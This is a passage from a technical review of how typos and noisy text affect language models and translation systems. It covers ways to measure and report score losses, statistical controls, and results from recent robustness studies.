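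The design favours that conclusion because few words of ten letters or more have exactly the same letters as another word, so the models rarely needed context to identify them. Context matters more for short words such as "form" and "from". Llama models also read from left to right, so the vector for a word's last fragment can't include anything later in the sentence. A model that writes out the whole restored problem, as Qwen3-30B did, can use the words on both sides of a scrambled word. The finding therefore concerns how these models first recognise long words, and they may still use context later.

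### Where people and models part ways

Heavily scrambled text can be harder for people than for a good model. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the arithmetic problems with every eligible word scrambled. Zhuo and colleagues call such text almost unreadable for humans, but neither they nor Cao and colleagues tested human readers. A patient reader could probably decode the problem about the robe, but not at normal reading speed.

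Models can also fail on text that gives people no trouble. In the H-Net comparison, the token-based model did little better than guessing on text in random capitals, which people can read easily. Altıntaş and colleagues found an average relative drop of 53% in performance when questions used decorative versions of ordinary letters, such as letters in circles. The drop was only 11% with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such letters to plain ones before it cuts the text. These changes are not typos, because they affect how letters look or how a computer stores them.

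A test designer therefore can't use a language model to check whether people can read noisy text. A strong model would decipher scrambled text that most people would give up on, and a weaker one would fail on text that anyone can read.

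## Measuring the loss and reporting it

Different ways of expressing the gap between a system's clean and noisy scores can rank systems in different orders.

### Absolute and relative drops

Let *C* be the clean score, *T* the score on the same items with typos, and *b* the score expected from guessing. The last column shows a fall from 50% to 45% on four-option questions.

| Measure | Formula | Fall from 50 to 45 |
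|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *C* − *T* | 5 points |
| Relative drop | (*C* − *T*) / *C* | 10% |
| Loss of above-chance accuracy | (*C* − *T*) / (*C* − *b*) | 20% |
| Share of answers that change | changed answers / all answers | Unknown without the individual answers |

The absolute drop in score is the easiest measure to understand, but it ignores the starting score. Losing five points is a small loss for a system that scored 90, but it is a third of the score for a system that scored 15.

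The relative drop accounts for a system's accuracy on clean text, but it can understate the harm to very accurate systems. A fall from 98% to 96% is a relative drop of 2%, although the number of errors has doubled. A fall from 60% to 58% is a larger relative drop, 3.3%, with only 5% more errors.

The size of a system's loss in score doesn't show whether it is the better choice for noisy text. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which typos lower one system's BLEU score from 40 to 38 and leave another's at 37. The first system is more sensitive to typos, but it still translates the noisy text better.

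### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%. A model that scores 50% is therefore about 25 points above chance, and if noise lowers its score to 45%, it loses a fifth of that margin.

The correction rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the formula (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *a* is accuracy and *b* is chance accuracy. With *k* equally likely options, this becomes (*ka* − 1) / (*k* − 1), the version in *FactoryBench* (2026). In the example, 50% becomes 0.333 and 45% becomes 0.267, which is 20% lower.

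Without a correction for guessing, a hard benchmark can make a model look robust because its clean score is already close to chance. Suppose a model scores 28% on clean four-option questions. If typos made every question unreadable, it would still score about 25% by guessing, a drop of only three points, or 11% in relative terms.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested the language model Phi-4 with typos in half the words of each question. Accuracy fell from 76.91% to 70.08% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 41.29% to 38.84% on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. The relative drop was larger on MMLU (8.9% against 5.9%), but as a share of above-chance accuracy, the drop was larger on GPQA (15% against 13%). The GPQA loss was only 11 questions out of 448, so this reversal could be luck. Even so, the smaller relative drop is no evidence that Phi-4 handles typos better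 on GPQA.

The corrected figure becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance. If chance is 25% and a model falls from 26% to 25.5%, it has lost 50% of its above-chance accuracy, but the half-point drop may be random variation. Choosing easier questions is better than reporting that 50%.

The chance level also needs checking. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* sets it at the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is above 25% on a four-option test if one option is correct more often than the others. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the Hugging Face user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have the nominal ten options, and that the rest have between three and nine. Guessing would therefore score between 10.2% and 14%, depending on how many options the remaining questions have.

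### Answers that change

Average accuracy can stay the same while answers to individual questions change, so counting the changed answers gives information that the average doesn't. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put a long string of meaningless made-up words before exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change. But its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by an average of 19.7 points. Typos could also raise accuracy on some questions while lowering it on others.

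A model can perform badly even if few of its answers change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies the effect of reordering answer options, notes that a model can keep the same wrong answer throughout. Changed answers also include wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers, so testers should count changes in correctness separately.

In translation, almost any change to the input alters the wording of the output a little, so testers measure how similar the translations of the clean and noisy inputs are. Niu and colleagues score each translation against the other with BLEU and take the harmonic mean. This needs no reference translation, and in their experiments it closely tracked the relative drop in quality. But a system can score badly when both translations are good but worded differently, and it can score well when both contain the same mistake.

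Peters and Martins use another measure that needs no reference. They estimate the quality of each translation with a model that reads only the source and the translation, then subtract:

ΔQE = QE(clean source, translation of clean text) − QE(clean source, translation of noisy text).

Both terms use the clean source. Peters and Martins also give COMET the clean source when they have reference translations. The score should measure whether the translation conveys what the writer meant, and a misspelled source could cause errors in the scoring model as well as in the translation system.

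### The slope against noise

A test at several noise levels produces a curve, and COMET-slope, Peters and Martins's summary of it, reduces the curve to one number. For each noise level *p*, the share of words with a typo, let *d* be the COMET score at that level minus the clean score. The method fits a straight line through the clean score, with the slope

slope = Σ(*p* × *d*) / Σ*p*².

The result estimates how many COMET points the system would lose if every word had a typo. It ranged from about −1 to −77 in the experiments.

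A straight line can badly misrepresent the effect of light noise. Suppose that a score falls by 1 point with typos in 10% of words, by 5 points at 50% and by 25 points at 100%. The slope is −21.9, which implies a loss of 2.2 points at the 10% level, more than twice the real loss. The formula also gives heavy noise far more weight than light noise. With ten levels from 10% to 100%, the top three carry 64% of the weight and the 10% level carries 0.3%. The level closest to ordinary typing hardly affects the slope, so testers should publish the whole curve.

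### A paired comparison

Because the clean and noisy tests use the same items, the tester can compare the results item by item. For example, if a model answers 90% of 1,000 clean questions correctly, the comparison might show that typos turned 50 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 850 | 50 | 900 |
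| Wrong on clean text | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The net loss is 3 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of questions, depends only on the answers that changed. If *w* answers turn wrong and *r* turn right among *n* items, it is

√(*w* + *r* − (*w* − *r*)² / *n*) / *n*.

In the example, the standard error is √(70 − 0.9) / 1,000, or 0.83 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the tester treated the two runs as independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000), or 1.43 points, and the interval would run from 0.2 to 5.8 points. An unpaired test would need almost three times as many questions to be equally precise.

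*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing when comparing two models and gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If answers change as often as in the example, about 600 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points. Detecting a loss of 1 point, which is plausible at realistic typo rates, with the same probability takes about 5,500 questions.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but noisy copies of the same question are not, and neither are its translations. MGSM, the mathematics test set that Zhao and colleagues used, repeats the same 250 problems in different languages. In Miller's analysis of 2,500 such items, the standard error was 0.86 points when he ignored the repetition and 1.62 when he grouped the versions of each problem.

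### Repeating the typos and the runs

A single noisy copy of a question tests only one set of typos, so a model that can answer the question with three out of four possible typos will show either no loss or complete failure. Averaging over a whole test removes some of this random variation, but not all. Kodavali and Singh generated their noisy data with three random seeds and report standard deviations between 0.47 and 1.01 points on MMLU. Gemma 7B lost only 0.8 points on that test with typos in 10% of the words, so one seed would not be enough to measure such a small loss.

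Many language models also give different answers to exactly the same text, because they choose their words partly at random. Adapting Miller's formula to a typo test with *K* noisy copies and *R* clean runs of each question gives

(standard error)² = (*V*_items + *V*_noisy / *K* + *V*_clean / *R*) / *n*.

*V*_items is how much the true loss varies between questions, *V*_noisy is how much the score on one question varies between its noisy copies, and *V*_clean is how much that score varies between clean runs. More noisy copies and clean runs shrink the last two terms, but only more questions can shrink the first.

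Miller advises against making a model more predictable by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions. Testers should use the setting that users have and average repeated answers. On multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, they can instead record the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which removes the randomness.

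The spread between repeated runs, or between typo seeds, is only part of the margin of error. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a completely predictable model would have no spread, yet its score would still depend on which questions were in the test. Repetition is still worthwhile. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired difference between two models has to reach 11 points to be significant, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated answers.

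Random variation also inflates measures that count changes in both directions. Zhang and colleagues run each clean question 20 times, measure the instability between these runs, and subtract it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split the variation in a model's correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question, and call the second share brittleness. They ran each version only once, so they treat the part they attribute to the wording as an upper limit.

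Reporting only the worst result overstates the typical loss. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop within each group of alterations, such as typos and spacing changes. Suppose five kinds of noise each lower the score by 2 points and every measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The largest of the five measured losses will average about 3.2 points.

### Controls

A drop in score has several possible explanations besides fragility. Each control below tests one of them.

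| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the clean run | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Put a spelling corrector before the model | Typos that removed the information needed to answer |
| Ask people to answer the noisy items | Typos that changed the task or made it unreadable |
| Match the share of changed words across noise types | One type looking worse because it hits more words |
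| Put typos in the question and the instructions separately | Misread instructions passing for a misread question |

Running the clean test twice shows how many answers change without any added typos. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If two clean runs in the earlier example differed on 40 answers, more than half of the 70 changes in the typo test could be ordinary variation.

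The repeated run should also go through the typo program, with the rate set to zero. Kodavali and Singh report that Gemma 2 2B scored 7.35% on clean MMLU-Pro questions and 22.17% with typos in 10% of the words. The clean score is below chance, and typos are unlikely to triple a score, yet they describe the model as robust. The model also scored between 7% and 8% in three tests that kept the questions clean but altered one answer option, so another ordinary clean run might not have exposed the problem. The runs with typos may have used different settings from the clean runs, which a run through the typo program at a rate of zero would have revealed.

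If a spelling corrector restores the score, the noisy text still contained enough information. If it doesn't, the corrector may have failed, so the tester should check the corrected text. The tester should also run the corrector on the clean text, where it can introduce errors. In Peters and Martins's tests on clean English, a simple corrector lowered scores by up to 0.45 COMET points and a large neural one by at most 0.11.

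Romanou and colleagues had a language model check whether their alterations preserved the answer, and had three experts check samples of the riskiest alterations. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases, but this result doesn't replace the reading check described earlier.

To separate the effect of typos in the question from that of typos in the instructions, the tester needs four versions of each prompt: clean, typos in the question, typos in the instructions, and typos in both. Suppose the scores are 80, 74, 77 and 68, in that order. The separate losses are 6 and 3 points, but the combined loss is 12, which is 3 points more than their sum. Liu and colleagues used the same design in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) to separate the effect of typos from that of learners' English. The tester should also count answers in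 the wrong format separately.

### A reporting checklist

According to *perturber* (2026), which describes a standard program for altering text, researchers keep writing their own versions of the same alterations, and small differences between them make the published results hard to compare. A report on a typo test should therefore include:

- the clean and noisy scores, the number of items and the chance level
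- the absolute drop with a confidence interval from the paired comparison, grouping related items
- how many answers turned wrong and how many turned right
- a separate result for each type and level of noise, with the share of words that changed
- the number of noisy copies and clean runs
- the exact model, its temperature and the full prompt, showing where the typos went
- the results of the controls, including the number of items whose correct answer changed or became unclear
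- for translation, the scoring model and the source text it received
- the noisy texts, the generator's settings and the individual answers

### What each result permits

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls clearly, and people still answer correctly | The system is fragile under this noise at this rate | Its users will see the same loss |
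| The confidence interval for the drop includes zero | The test did not establish a loss | Typos have no effect |
| The whole interval lies within a limit set in advance, such as 1 point either way | Any average effect of this noise is smaller than that limit | No individual answer depends on the typos |
| The average barely moves, but more answers change than between clean runs | The noise makes individual answers less reliable | The system is robust |
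| The score recovers after spelling correction | The system failed to use information that the text contained | Correction will help equally with other noise |
| People do as badly as the system | The noise has damaged the items | The system is fragile |
| The clean score is close to chance | The test is too hard to measure robustness | The system is robust because it lost little |
| One system has a smaller relative drop than another | It is less sensitive to this noise, if the difference exceeds the margin of error | It is the better choice for noisy text |

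## What typo tests show about machine translation

None of the systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested scored above 9 BLEU when every word contained a keyboard error. Small translation systems built since then still break down under such noise, but larger ones lose far less quality. The best controlled evidence comes from Peters and Martins (2024), who compared old and new kinds of system on the same misspelled text. The systems they tested are now dated too, and the evidence on newer ones is harder to interpret because most of it comes from social media posts.

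### Four systems, four kinds of typo

Peters and Martins started from FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences, and misspelled between 10% and 100% of the words in the source text. An altered word had two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter missing, a letter doubled, or a letter from a neighbouring key. They translated from English into German, French, Korean and Portuguese, and back, with four systems:

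- **OPUS**, a family of small models with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch for one language pair
- **NLLB**, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on translated text in 202 languages
- **Tower**, a language model with seven billion parameters, derived from Llama 2 and tuned for translation
- **GPT-3.5**, an OpenAI language model whose size and training data are not public

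On clean text, OPUS was within about 3 COMET points of the best system in seven of the eight directions, and 3.9 points behind in English to German. The table shows each system's clean score for English to German and, below it, the points the system would lose if every word had an error, estimated from the slope described in the previous section.

| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
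| Clean score | 84.6 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Loss with neighbouring keys | 74.1 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 8.2 |
| Loss with swaps | 73.6 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| Loss with deletions | 69.4 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| Loss with doubled letters | 56.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

OPUS lost the most points in every translation direction and with every kind of typo. GPT-3.5 lost at most 10.3 points, except when translating from Korean. The two systems had similar scores on clean text, so those scores would not have predicted this difference.

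Heavy noise can also make a translation less accurate while leaving it fluent, so someone who can't read the source may not notice the errors. Peters and Martins estimated fluency by checking how well GPT-2, an older English language model, could predict the translated text. From French to English, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as more words had their characters swapped, although NLLB would lose about 21 COMET points with a swap in every word.

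### What could explain the difference

OPUS differs from the other systems in size, training data and number of languages, so the main comparison can't show which difference matters. Peters and Martins repeated the English-to-French swap test with three more models. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters held up about as well as the one with 3.3 billion. M2M-1.2B, another multilingual model of nearly the same size, was almost as fragile as OPUS. So neither size nor training on many languages is enough to make a system robust.

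A version of NLLB with 600 million parameters fell between the two extremes, so size may matter within one family of models. But the small version was also trained differently, to imitate an NLLB model with 54 billion parameters.

None of the open models used methods designed to make them robust, so deliberate training on typos, as in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiments, doesn't explain the improvement. Larger and messier training text might explain it, since it would contain more misspellings, but Peters and Martins did not test this or determine the cause.

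They did check how the tokenizers reacted. The table gives the average number of tokens per word, with and without keyboard errors.

| System | English, clean | English, with errors | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.29 | 2.62 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 2.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 1.71 | 2.34 |

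The errors more than doubled OPUS's token count in both languages, which is consistent with its fragility, but the pattern doesn't hold for the other systems. In English, the count rose by 80% for GPT-3.5 and 57% for NLLB, yet GPT-3.5 lost only about a third as many points as NLLB. Something other than the number of tokens must explain that gap. Even deleting letters increases the number of tokens, and the extra tokens slow translation.

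### From typos to social media posts

Systems that handled synthetic typos well also tended to translate social media text well. In English-to-French translation of the Reddit posts in MTNT, GPT-3.5 scored 81.3, Tower 80.7, NLLB 79.2 and OPUS 77.5.

Typos can explain only part of this ranking. GPT-3.5 led OPUS by 1.1 points on clean English-to-French text and by 3.8 points on MTNT, an increase of 2.7 points. A rough estimate from the slopes is that MTNT's misspelling rate of about 2.2% would account for 1.0 to 1.5 points of that increase, depending on the type of error. That leaves at least a point for slang, unfamiliar topics and other differences between Reddit and FLORES.

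Further training on Reddit posts also helped a good deal, raising OPUS's score from 77.5 to 79.4. That is slightly higher than NLLB's score without such training, although NLLB is 14 times as large and far more robust to typos.

MultiLexNorm allows a closer comparison because it pairs social media messages with cleaned versions. The table shows how much estimated translation quality fell when the systems received the original messages instead of the cleaned ones. Between 7% and 9% of the words were noisy.

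| System | English to German | German to English | English to Spanish | Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The most and least robust systems were the same as in the synthetic test, but the gap between them was smaller. From German to English, OPUS lost seven times as many points as GPT-3.5 with synthetic keyboard errors, but only three times as many on real messages. In the same direction, NLLB lost less than Tower with all four kinds of synthetic typo, but more on real messages. A typo test can therefore separate a very fragile system from a very robust one, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar systems will do better on social media.

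### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector can repair the text before the translation system receives it. Peters and Martins tried two on English text. JamSpell is a fast program that bases its corrections on three words at a time. The other, mT5-Large, is a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained on misspelled text. It uses much more context, but it is slow and sometimes invents words.

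Both correctors repaired much of the damage. When every word contained a swap, the noisy text scored 40.0 on chrF, which measured its similarity to the original. JamSpell raised this to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. Missing letters were the hardest to restore, especially for JamSpell, which reached only 63.5. The comparison favours mT5 somewhat, because the researchers chose the version of mT5 that did best on misspelled sentences from another part of FLORES.

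The benefit of correcting typos depended on the translation system. When at least half the words had typos, correction by mT5 raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it.

Spelling correction slightly lowers translation scores on clean text, which matters more for a robust system because it has less to gain from correction. On clean English-to-German text, JamSpell lowered OPUS's score by 0.44 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.30. Based on the slopes, keyboard errors would cause the same losses if they affected 0.6% of the words for OPUS, or nearly 4% for GPT-3.5. Even if JamSpell fixed every typo, it would probably not be worth using with GPT-3.5 on text with fewer errors than that.

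On the Reddit posts, correction lowered the scores of all four systems by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The posts contain few misspellings, and both correctors were trained on other kinds of text. Some translations still improved. When Tower translated the posts into French, correction by mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and worsened 34.5%, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%.

Peters and Martins also calculated that always picking the best of three translations, one without correction and one with each corrector, would have raised the four systems' scores by 0.8 to 1.1 points. But they picked using the reference translations, which a real user doesn't have. To get the same benefit, a program would have to recognise which sentences need correcting.

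### Translation systems in 2025 and 2026

Results on newer systems rarely show the effect of misspellings alone. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) notes that most translation benchmarks still use formal text.

The largest recent comparison is the translation competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report on 60 systems. The organisers took English and Japanese posts from the social network Mastodon, choosing threads for their non-standard writing. They then used a program to select the texts that looked hardest to translate.

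Professional annotators who marked errors in the translations placed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. In ten of those, it did at least as well as the human translators. These rankings combine social media with news, fiction and other texts, so they don't measure robustness. The hardest texts were transcripts of speech, probably because of speech recognition errors. These errors are also noise, but they usually replace whole words.

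A separate part of the competition used RoCS-MT, a set of English Reddit texts with misspellings, missing vowels, abbreviations and other non-standard writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the main human evaluation for translation from English to both Russian and Serbian, but on RoCS-MT it came 13th for Russian and 10th for Serbian. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that even the best systems still struggle with non-standard input.

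The rankings are weak evidence for that conclusion because COMETKiwi, an automatic metric, produced the RoCS-MT results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first on RoCS-MT in both languages, was trained using automatic metrics, and it did better in the competition's automatic rankings than in its human ones. COMETKiwi also rewarded some systems for copying stretched words such as "mooooorreeee" without translating them. Gemini's low rank may therefore reflect the metric more than how well Gemini translates Reddit posts.

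RoCS-MT could support a better test because it has the original posts, hand-corrected versions and reference translations, the combination Peters and Martins were looking for. A tester could translate both versions of each post and score both translations against the same reference. To isolate the effect of misspellings, the tester would also need a third version that corrects only the spelling and keeps the slang and abbreviations.

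The reference translations are also a problem, because translators disagree about how to handle informal writing. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the instructions behind four sets of translated social media text. All four correct ordinary misspellings, but they differ on stretched words such as "niceeee". RoCS-MT translates them in their normal form, while the other three stretch the translation too. A stretched word differs from its standard form only by extra letters, as a typo might, but the writer usually means something by it. A system that translates "niceeee" as a plain "nice" would match the RoCS-MT style but not that of the other three.

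Scores on noisy text can also change for reasons unrelated to how well a system handles the noise. On MMTC, a set of French tweets with English translations, NLLB beat two language models by up to about 10 COMET points. Many of the tweets begin with a list of usernames, which NLLB mostly copied and the language models left out. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave one of the language models, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, explicit translation instructions, its score rose by up to about 9 points and the gap disappeared.

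Some failures were due to spelling. One French message uses "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"), to ask Thomas to leave Nabila. Gemma 2 translated the word as "stopped", with or without the instructions. The same model handled "cryign and shakigm" correctly, where some letters are misplaced or wrong but the words still look close to the intended ones. A phonetic spelling can be much further from the standard one, and the four typos in the FLORES test include nothing like it.

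### Misspelled instructions

Users who translate with a language model can make typos in the instruction as well as in the source text. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) kept the source text clean and changed only the instructions, starting from four prompts that teams had used at WMT in 2024. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs with 500 passages each.

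The researchers altered the prompts in seven ways, then measured the correlation between translation quality and the altered prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as the prompt became less similar to the original, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Change to the instructions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random typos | 0.77 |
| Phonetic spellings, such as "Translejt" | 0.75 |
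| Informal wording and misspellings | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and some typos | 0.49 |
| Learners' phrasing and misspellings | 0.44 |
| Informal wording | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing | 0.18 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that spelling errors do the most harm and that simplified phrasing does little. With one prompt, simpler phrasing was even associated with better translations. They suggest that random typos did the most harm because models have seen realistic errors in training.

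However, a correlation measures how consistently quality falls, not how far. The random typos also covered a wider range of error rates, up to an error at every character, while the common misspellings stopped at a 40% chance per character. A wider range tends to produce a higher correlation even if each error does the same damage. The table therefore doesn't prove that one random typo is worse than one common misspelling.

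The choice of prompt mattered more than most of the realistic errors. A good prompt with a few mistakes could still beat a poor one without any, and the best prompt for one model was sometimes the worst for another. A minimal prompt, with only the language names and the source text, did reasonably well but not as well as the best full instructions.

Most of the lost points came from failing to follow instructions rather than from worse translation. With more errors in the prompt, the models more often repeated the source text, added remarks such as "here is your translation", or answered in the wrong language. Extra remarks lower a translation's automatic score even though a person can ignore them. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o-mini added little, so its lower scores more often meant that the translation itself was worse.

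COMET is also poor at detecting answers in the wrong language. It can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. Anyone testing misspelled instructions should therefore check the output language separately and remove extra remarks before scoring the translation.

The models often translated correctly even when random typos made the instructions unreadable to people. Some first tried to repair the prompt, and Llama 3.1 tried to decode one prompt as a cipher. The models could still guess the task because the researchers left the language names and the source text unchanged. A user who mistypes the name of the target language may not get the same result.

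## What typo tests show about language models

Typos lower language models' scores on exam questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and translation. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third of the score on clean text, depending on the task, the number of typos and whether the noise can alter numbers. Most of the evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

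### Searched typos in 2024

In 2024, Gan and colleagues ran their search for harmful typos on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They searched separately against Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, then tested the other models in the table on the typos chosen for Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
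| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72 | 68 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 81 |

Random typos did much less harm, both to Mistral-7B and to other models. Four of them lowered Vicuna-33B's score by less than one point, and Gemma-7B scored slightly higher with them than without. The typos chosen against Mistral-7B also hurt Vicuna-33B much more than random ones did, so they probably fall on words that are important for any model. In the arithmetic problems, the search often picked words such as "two", "each" and "total".

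Gan and colleagues take GPT-4's small drops in performance as a sign that it understands text about as well as people do. But nobody searched for typos that would cause GPT-4 itself to make mistakes, and the test used only 100 problems, so the model's worst-case performance could be much lower.

Later studies mostly place typos at random. Kodavali and Singh cite the 2024 search as an inspiration for their tests, but they choose the words at random.

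### Which tasks lose most

Zhao and colleagues ran their MulTypo test on 18 models. They used three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, and tested each size in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests.

Typos lowered scores most in mathematics, where the instruction-tuned Qwen models' average fell from about 40 to 27 with 70 typos per hundred words. Scores fell least in inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Ten typos per hundred words hardly changed Qwen's inference score, and the OLMo models' score fell by less than ten points under the heaviest noise.

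Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A model that guesses gets about 33% on the inference task and 25% on the multiple-choice tasks, but almost nothing in mathematics, so only the mathematics score can fall close to zero. The table shows the losses, corrected for guessing, for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in four languages as the noise rose from 10 to 70 typos per hundred words.

| Task | Relative drop | Loss of above-chance accuracy |
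|---|---|---|
| Inference | 23% | 56% |
| Reading comprehension | 19% | 29% |
| Exam questions | 28% | 66% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 28% |

After the correction, inference lost twice the share that mathematics did. The result comes from only one model, and the comparison starts from text that already has some typos. Still, it suggests that inference is robust only to light noise.

A length limit may also have exaggerated the fall in mathematics scores. Zhao and colleagues let the models write at most 200 tokens per problem. A model that first writes out a cleaned-up version of the problem, as Qwen3-30B did in Zhuo and colleagues' scrambling tests, could reach the limit before it gives its answer.

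### Hard questions and scores near chance

Kodavali and Singh tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions with typos, doubled letters or missing letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. Every model lost accuracy on MMLU's exam questions. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points with typos in 10% of the words and by 6.1 points with typos in 50%. At the 50% rate, it fell by 5.4 points with missing letters and by 2.7 points with doubled letters.

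On GPQA's harder science questions, the researchers found no clear trend. They suggest that the questions are so hard that typos barely matter. But scores without typos ranged from 24% to 41%, and random guessing would get 25%, so most of the models had little accuracy to lose. With 448 questions, a score of 30% also has a margin of error of about four points.

The three models furthest above chance on the clean version of GPQA (Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini) scored lower on all nine noisy versions, by an average of three points. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B scored 25.2% on the clean version and higher on all nine noisy ones.

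The 27 losses in 27 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model's nine comparisons share one clean run. If that run scored high by chance, all nine would look like losses. Kodavali and Singh also report two clean GPQA scores for the Llama model, 34.4% and 31.9%, and using the lower one would reduce its average loss to about one point.

A hard test on which guessing rarely works helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Accuracy fell as typos increased for nearly every model and language, and the larger models held up better. With only 60 problems, a score can easily be off by ten points, so the size of each loss is uncertain. Still, the losses suggest that difficulty alone does not hide the effect of typos.

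### Model size

The table shows how much the scores of the instruction-tuned models in MulTypo's test fell with 10 typos per hundred words, averaged over tasks and languages. The losses in points are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
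| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The larger Gemma and OLMo models lose a clearly smaller share of their scores to typos than the smaller ones do, while Qwen models don't improve steadily with size. But the largest Gemma lost as many points as the smallest. Its relative drop is smaller because its average score on clean text is about 61, compared with 24 for the smallest. The smallest models also scored close to chance on some tasks, which limits how many points they could lose. These results therefore don't show whether larger models read misspelled words better or just solve more problems even when the text is clean.

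Comparing models further apart in size gives a clearer result. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one error into each of 10% of the words, either a letter from a neighbouring key or a swap of adjacent characters. With swaps, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points on GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost 13. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the smaller model lost 8 points and the larger one lost almost nothing. The two models also belong to different releases, so size may not explain the whole gap.

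Model size does not reliably predict robustness to typos across model families. In Kodavali and Singh's test, typos in half the words lowered Phi-4's MMLU score by 6.8 points and Gemma 7B's by only 3.4, although Phi-4 is larger, with 14 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6 points. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the two Phi models saw few typos in training because their training text was unusually clean and partly machine-written, but they did not test this.

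### Instruction tuning and worked examples

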